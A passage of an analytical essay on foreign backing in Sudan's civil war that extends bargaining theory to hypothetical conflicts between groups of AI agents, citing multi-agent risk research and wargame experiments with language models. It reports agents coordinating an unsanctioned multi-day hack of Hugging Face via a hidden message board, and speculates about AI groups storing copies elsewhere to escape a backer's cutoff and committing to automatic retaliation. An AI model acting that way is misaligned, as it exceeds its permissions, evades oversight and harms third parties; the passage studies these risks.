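The evidence on the army's backers is thinner. Reuters reports that Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have given it political backing and varying degrees of military support. CIVICUS's *Sudan* (2026) reads the UN mission's report as naming Egypt and Russia among the countries that supply the warring parties, but the mission said its inquiry into the army's supporters was at an early stage. According to allAfrica's *While Washington Calls for an Arms Embargo, Sudan's Arms Market Increases*, the Sudanese news outlet Ayin traced a November 2023 contract, worth about €111 million, for the Turkish company Baykar to supply six combat drones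 and 600 warheads. Ayin also linked some of the army's drones to Iran and Pakistan. Fides News Agency's *Sudan's War and the Arms Trade That Supplies Both Sides* (2026) reports that some supply networks arm both sides.

Uppsala's rule on commercial arms sales might exclude the Baykar contract from external support, so the data could understate the army's foreign help.

Iran gave Sudan's army military help and then suspended it, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025*, but the war did not end. Although the army lost El Fasher and the Heglig oil field in the last months of 2025, it had other suppliers and recovered ground in Kordofan in 2026. A side with several backers can survive losing one, which a model with a single backer on each side does not allow for.

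Several of the states involved have also been running the peace talks. In September 2025 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE, known as the Quad, proposed a three-month truce, then a permanent ceasefire and a nine-month transition to civilian rule. By February 2026 all four had accepted the text of an American peace plan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE pledges US$500mil for Sudan aid as Washington gathers donors* (2026), but neither the army nor the RSF had. Africanews' *U.S.-brokered peace efforts for Sudan encounter new obstacles* (2026) reported that in August the army was insisting that the RSF first leave the cities it held, and that the RSF replied that this amounted to surrender.

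The commitment problem here concerns cities instead of weapons. Cunningham's argument that outside states block settlements does not quite fit, because the outside states agreed on a text before the fighters did. But a backer gives up little by signing a text. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained in December that countries with influence over the two sides had not used it fully.

Sudan also raises a question for Anderson's theory. None of the states supplying the two sides faces a nuclear-armed rival backing the other, so by his logic they have less reason to hold back, yet none has sent its own army to decide the war. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a government that denies involvement cannot openly send its army. Cost may also be a factor. Nothing published so far shows which matters more.

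In November 2026 the UN envoy, Pekka Haavisto, still hoped for talks with the RSF before Christmas, according to The National's *Talks with RSF on transition to civilian rule in Sudan* (2026). Burhan had repeatedly rejected ceasefires and vowed to fight until he defeated the RSF. On 2 December the UAE left the Quad, citing a lack of consensus on how to end the war. Analysts linked the decision to the Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh's campaign to become UN secretary-general, and one expected scrutiny of the UAE's "ongoing backing of the RSF" to continue.

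The UAE has left the mediation group, but there is no public evidence that it has cut off supplies to the RSF. When it left, the war was moving in the army's favour and a string of senior RSF commanders were changing sides. If Emirati support did stop and the RSF collapsed soon afterwards, historians would find it hard to judge, as with Kabul in 2021, how much the withdrawal had contributed. The RSF was already losing commanders, and the UAE's reasons for withdrawing would have come partly from the war and partly from New York.

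## Conflicts between groups of AI systems with outside backers

Two groups of AI agents could come into a conflict that resembles a civil war with foreign backers. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as a language model that can run software and send messages. The two groups might want incompatible things, such as control of the same computer network, and each might get computing power, money, access to systems or legal protection from an outside state, company or group of AI systems.

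There is no known conflict between groups of AI systems with outside backers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Those agents were acting together, not fighting a war as backed factions. Any account of how backers would affect such a war is reasoning by analogy.

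In a civil war, no authority stands above the government and the rebels, but AI agents run on machines that somebody owns, usually in a country with police and courts. The comparison therefore holds only if the owners and the authorities cannot stop the agents or do not want to. This could happen if the machines are in several countries or if a state protects one group, much as a neighboring state can shelter rebels.

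### What researchers have studied

Two research agendas address related questions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly shared interests that could be made better for one agent without making it worse for another. They trace it partly to private information and weak commitments, the same two causes as in the bargaining model of war. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same model. Both focus mainly on the agents and the people they act for. Clifton suggests that an outsider might estimate each side's strength for them. He also notes that current methods for teaching AI agents to cooperate assume only two players.

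Some experiments add a third party. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language-model agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent's outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Agents attacked in 65 percent of the 80 games with two agents and in 81.3 percent of the games with three.

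The third agent in these games was a possible attacker, not a backer, and much of the increase may come from having one more agent that could attack. If every agent attacked independently with the same probability, a rate of 65 percent with two agents would imply 79 percent with three. The models differed widely in how often they attacked, which would lower the 79 percent figure somewhat.

In other experiments, language models play states. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a model plays the leader of a nuclear-armed power deciding whether to intervene abroad, and in one scenario its country already backs separatists in two provinces of a neighbour. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) simulates six fictional nations, one of which faces a dilemma over whether to intervene. No published experiment appears to have given two opposed groups of AI agents outside backers and measured the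 effect.

### Cheaper fighting

In the models of civil war, backers that pay for the fighting narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Clifton cites a related result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. When two sides know the costs of war but not each other's strength, a peaceful settlement that both would accept exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could be.

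Suppose an AI group is in the position of the rebels in the earlier example, with a one-in-three chance of being strong. Even a strong group would accept a share of 0.32, which leaves the opponent 0.68, more than the 0.65 it can expect from fighting. If backers pay half of both sides' costs, a strong group would need 0.36 to settle. That leaves the opponent 0.64, less than the 0.69 it can now expect from fighting, so no single settlement is acceptable to both a strong group and the opponent.

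A backer can reduce an AI group's losses from fighting only if fighting uses up something that the group wants to keep and the backer can replace. Computing power fits that description, but copies of an AI system may not, because software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A group loses little when an opponent shuts down some of its copies if it can restart them from a file. This suggests that losses from fighting could be small, and the range of deals both sides would accept narrow, before any backer arrives.

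A backer that supplies computing power from its own data centre could withdraw it at once, whereas a state cannot recall rifles it has already delivered. The backer could therefore enforce a truce by threatening to cut off a group that broke it. The threat would be weaker if the group had stored copies of itself elsewhere and could find another supplier.

Announcing a cutoff of support in advance could be dangerous, since in the bargaining model rebels fight while foreign interest lasts. In Chupilkin's experiment, when two agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack, on average after fewer than two peaceful periods. The end of a game differs from the end of outside support, so this result is only suggestive. No source examines a backer that cuts off computing power, so the effects described here are inferred.

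### Hidden strength

More capable AI systems would not necessarily be better at avoiding wars that start because neither side can see how strong the other is. Hammond and colleagues argue that such failures come from the agents' incentives, not from a lack of ability. Outside backers would add to the uncertainty if neither group could see how much computing power the other could call on, just as a government cannot tell what rebels have done with foreign cash.

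Agents that can read each other's code might have less reason to hide information. Hammond and colleagues cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which agents reveal private information only if guaranteed that doing so will not leave them worse off. Hammond and colleagues also note that an AI system could commit to erasing confidential information, which people cannot do at will. An AI inspector might therefore count a group's machines, report only the group's chance of winning and delete everything else it learned.

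Reading a group's code shows how the group will behave, but not how many copies a backer will pay to run next month. Clifton describes two countries that settle a territorial dispute by accepting a randomly drawn outcome from a war simulator they both trust. A side with a 0.2 chance of winning would have an expected payoff of 0.2 from the draw and 0.12 from a real war, because the draw avoids the losses from fighting. With backers, the simulator would also have to account for how much support each of them would send. The loser's backer could still offer to pay for a real war after the draw.

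Non-binding public messages between the agents reduced the share of Chupilkin's games that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 percent. The agents already knew the rules and the ranking of outcomes, so the messages could reassure them about intentions, but there was no hidden strength to reveal.

### Promises that a backer can undo

Clifton discusses Tennenholtz's "program games" as a possible remedy for the commitment problem between software agents. In these games, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player gains by changing their own, because the other program would then defect.

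This works only if the code the other side reads is the code that controls the agent. In Clifton's example, two robots choose by pressing buttons, and a robot might press a different button from the one its program selected. Backers would probably make this problem worse, because they could retrain the group after it signed a deal or start a new group from an old copy that had promised nothing. Copying also makes disarmament harder to check, because a group that deletes its copies cannot easily prove that no others exist.

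Promises seem to help a great deal when they are binding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where self-interest leads players to a result that is worse for everyone. Without help, the models achieved about 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperating. This rose to about 70 percent when they could hand their decisions to a neutral mediator, and to 80 percent when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. The mediator followed a published plan and the payments were automatic, so the experiment assumed that agreements would be kept, which the parties to a commitment problem cannot count on.

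In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents write their own contracts, and whoever enforces a contract has to know its terms. The agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal. Outside backing for only one group would also make positions unequal, so it may lead to poor bargaining too, although the inequality in the experiment did not come from a backer.

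Stronger commitments could also make conflict worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent that can bind itself to a deal can also bind itself to a threat. Clifton describes a race to commit first, as when two drivers heading towards each other both throw away their steering wheels. A backer could join such a race on a group's behalf, for example by setting aside computing power for automatic retaliation.

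### Backers that gain from the conflict

Cunningham found that civil wars last much longer when an intervener has its own agenda. A backer of AI groups might have one, such as drawing a shared adversary's resources away from itself. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which two players compete against the same adversary for separate sets of prizes. One player can gain by giving resources to the other, because the adversary then moves some of its own resources away from the donor.

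Suppose the adversary has 100 units of computing power, the donor has 40 and competes for prizes worth 1 in total, and the recipient has 1 and competes for prizes worth 4 in total. In the standard solution, the weaker side in each contest wins a share of the prizes equal to half the ratio of its resources to its opponent's. The adversary does best by using 76 units against the donor, so the donor can expect to win 0.26. If the donor gives 5 units to the recipient, the adversary uses only 55 against the donor, whose expected winnings rise to 0.32.

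If the recipient and the adversary then made peace, the adversary could use all 100 units against the donor's remaining 35, and the donor's expected winnings would drop to 0.18. The donor therefore has a reason to keep the other war going, even without knowing exactly how strong everyone is. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) show in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* that in some cases such transfers reliably help both players even if they know the relevant resources only roughly. These results are about abstract players, and applying them to AI groups is an inference.

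Contracts between the two groups may not solve this problem. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If a backer paid one player an extra 2.5 for defecting, the two players would get 4.5 in total from mutual defection but only 4 from mutual cooperation. No contract for mutual cooperation could then leave both better off than mutual defection, though the player with the backer could still gain by paying the other to cooperate while it kept defecting. Tewolde and colleagues allow payments only between the players, so their result does not cover this case. To get both sides to cooperate, the backer would have to be a party to the contract, or someone would have to stop the backer's payments.

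A backer could block a deal only if the group it supported depended on its help. A group able to move to another company's machines could ignore its backer more easily than rebels whose camps are in one neighbouring country. But a backer with access to a group's code could retrain the group, and so have more control over it than most states have over the rebels they arm.

### Restraint and escalation

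Anderson argues that rival states limit their help to the sides they back in civil wars. Rival backers of AI groups would do the same only if they feared a clash with each other and had enough time to judge how the conflict was going. Computing power would suit limited support, since a supplier can adjust the amount from hour to hour.

Fear of escalation might be weaker here, however. Two rival companies risk lawsuits and lost customers rather than nuclear war, and secret backers might expect nobody to identify them. Like the neighbouring states in Lacina's criticism of Anderson, these backers might then send enough support to win, which could shorten the conflict.

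Speed is another difference. Hammond and colleagues warn that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. A backer that could not follow events in time might set a rule to send more computing power whenever its group lost ground. If the rival backer did the same, support on both sides could grow without anyone deciding to increase it. This scenario is inference, but automatic responses have a military precedent. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated.

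Experiments in which language models play states give mixed evidence on restraint. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which all five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland with eight models, with NATO as a possible enforcer and Russia as a spoiler that could weaken a joint response. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. The models' restraint therefore depended partly on how the prompt described the dispute, so these results provide little evidence on whether fear of a rival backer would restrain them.

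Researchers could test the effect of backing directly by changing Chupilkin's game. A third agent that could not attack would choose whether to cover part of one player's losses, and a fourth could do the same for the other player. The game would need numerical payoffs, because Chupilkin gave the agents only a preference ranking of the outcomes. Comparing games with no backer, one backer and two would show whether backing makes attacks more likely. The game would also have to continue after the first attack for researchers to study how long fighting lasts.
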